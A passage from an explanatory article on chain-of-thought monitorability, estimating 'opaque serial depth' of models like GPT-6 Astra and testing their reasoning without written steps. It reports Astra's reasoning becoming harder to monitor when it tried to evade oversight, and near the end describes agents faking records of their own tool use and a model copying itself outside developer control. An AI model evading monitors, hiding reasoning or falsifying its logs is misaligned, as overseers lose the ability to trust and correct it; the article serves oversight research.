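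- It can only take values that got their meaning from that training.
- Developers haven't changed the model to treat it as a different kind of data.

By this rule, DiffusionGemma has a high depth, because the model didn't learn weighted averages of token vectors from human text. Sheffield and colleagues consider the work on reading its vectors useful but expect such methods to become less effective as models grow. The invented symbols in *Thinking Without Words* weren't learned from human text either, so each one adds another forward pass to the depth. LLaDA passes only ordinary tokens and blanks between its steps, so its depth stays low.

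An ordinary chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule deliberately so that developers can calculate the depth from a planned design, since nobody knows before training how legible a model's writing will be.

Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can combine several operations. That gives Gemma 3 1B a bound of 1,954 steps, less than half the earlier figure. Its 22 layers that attend to nearby tokens contribute 73 steps each, the four that attend to the whole context contribute 79 each, and choosing the output token takes 32.

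For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a context of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

A model with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 96 × (56 + 15 + 17) = 8,448 steps. Doubling the context adds 96 steps, while doubling the layers adds 8,448. If the model fed back a vector 32,768 times instead of a readable token, the depth would be about 277 million steps.

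Among models with published weights, depth has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. Of these models, Sheffield and colleagues found none that reasons in ordinary text and has a depth above 17,000. Depth rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. They estimate that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

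That trend reflects choices developers could change. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) note that released models still have about 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. They see this as a missed opportunity, report that greater depth makes training more efficient, and argue for networks of up to ten million layers. Such a network could do far more serial work between tokens, even with an ordinary chain of thought.

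The measure can also overstate a model's ability to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because every layer repeatedly rescales two sets of 16 numbers, which accounts for 12,200 steps. Sheffield and colleagues accept that these steps can't support dangerous hidden reasoning, and call the result a flaw in their definition.

They still want companies to publish the figure. Redwood Research has separately proposed regular, externally verified reports on how far a company's architectures allow reasoning or communication outside the text. Direct tests of monitorability require a trained model, and their results depend on the tasks and prompts chosen. A company can estimate depth before training, when it can still choose another design. If it keeps its architecture secret, it could report the depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way.

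Different methods of counting serial operations give very different numbers for the same model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites Fabien Roger's estimate that GPT-3 performs about 400 serial operations per forward pass. The Redwood formula gives about 8,000, based on GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288.

### OpenAI's statement about Astra

OpenAI has given one such comparison. In early September 2026 The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, then about to be released, used "recurrent depth", meaning that it repeats a block of layers as looped transformers do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues quote this sentence, and IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) translates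 the full post and dates it to 2 September.

The post doesn't explain how OpenAI measured depth, and outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models released between GPT-4 and Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still fit the statement.

Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, also raised the possibility that the number of loops is a setting OpenAI currently keeps low but could easily increase. The post's review of published looped models is less alarming. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops, although a 3.5-billion-parameter model was trained with an average of 32.

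It is also unclear whether the statement refers to one token or a whole answer. The distinction doesn't matter for an ordinary transformer, because results return to the first layer only through readable tokens. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a looped design where it does matter. If all the loops share one attention cache, the first loop at a new position can read the last loop's output at the previous position. A result could then pass from the end of the computation back to its beginning without becoming text, and the depth would grow with every token. OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra shares its cache this way.

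### What models can solve without a chain

An upper bound gives only the most a model could do, so researchers also test what models actually do without writing out their reasoning. One measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Without a chain of thought, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an estimated time horizon of three minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports results for Astra on 37 benchmarks, including these:

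| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which left too few difficult tasks to estimate its time horizon reliably. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the usual method gave 2.5 hours, with a range from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

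A commenter objected that nobody had tested Astra on such tasks and that the data supported only a figure "somewhere north of 8 minutes". This is a good objection because the upper end of the range comes almost entirely from the assumption. Astra's abilities are also too uneven for one number to describe well. The same method gives a time horizon of 15 seconds for KenKen and over two hours for one monitoring task.

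A correct answer without written reasoning doesn't show how many dependent steps the model took. A network can follow ten lookups in fewer than ten steps by combining them in pairs, and it can use extra positions to work in parallel. Including the numbers from 1 to 500 in the prompt as filler raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12 points, although filler adds no serial depth.

Questions that link several facts are harder to shortcut. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, asked Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain airport is named, and each version of the question identifies the airport less directly:

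| The airport serves | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can link four or five facts without writing out the steps, and Sol two or three, based on 24 questions each asked at least 20 times. The test was informal, and a model may sometimes get the answer without working out every link. But accuracy fell as the questions got longer, as expected if each link uses some of a model's limited number of layers.

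Subramani suggests that looping could explain Astra's improvement even if its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. An ordinary model can't retrieve a fact from its early layers after its later layers have computed that the fact is needed. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it has another chance to retrieve the fact. Two models with the same depth could therefore differ a lot in how many facts they can link. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model in general, and outsiders don't have enough information to distinguish between the two explanations.

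Some evidence suggests that modest increases in depth help a lot. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that, among open-weight models, the time horizon without a chain of thought doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the time horizon about six times as long, raising GPT-5.5's from three minutes to 19. The match with the estimate for Astra is probably luck, because neither model's depth is public, deeper models usually have other advantages, and repeating a layer may help less than adding a new one.

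The same post quotes a warning from Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. They agreed that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. A limit of 80 layers, for example, hardly restricts problems whose steps combine in pairs, such as the shell game.

### Whether necessary text is honest

The most important case for monitoring is a task that requires written steps. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues tested models on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought, and looked for prompts that would let a model do the task without a monitor noticing. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the models struggled to do the task and evade the monitor at the same time. This is the most direct support for Korbak and colleagues' argument, because the models had to write useful reasoning and couldn't easily disguise it.

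The result applies to the models and prompts of 2025. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a model trained specifically to evade a monitor would eventually succeed, since a transformer can in theory hide a calculation inside ordinary-looking text. Opaque serial depth wouldn't change, because the tokens would still count as readable.

One way to look for hidden content is to have another model reword the chain after every step. If the first model then does much worse, it may have relied on something in the exact wording. Sheffield and colleagues discuss making this a requirement but decide against it, partly because developers couldn't check it before training. The test can raise false alarms, because rewording reduces some models' performance for harmless reasons, such as the loss of words that express doubt. It could also miss a model that hides its reasoning only on rare, important occasions.

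Astra shows that the depth figure is a poor guide to honesty. TNW (2026) reports that when Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In a later essay quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He had already written in his September post that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may still have contributed.

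They expect the most dangerous plans, such as setting up a copy of a model outside its developer's control, to take long serial reasoning that would have to appear in the text. But *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model would need only enough hidden reasoning to devise a trick like the one in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents faked some of the records of their own tool use. It could then do the rest of its planning in writing, inside tool calls that the monitor never sees.
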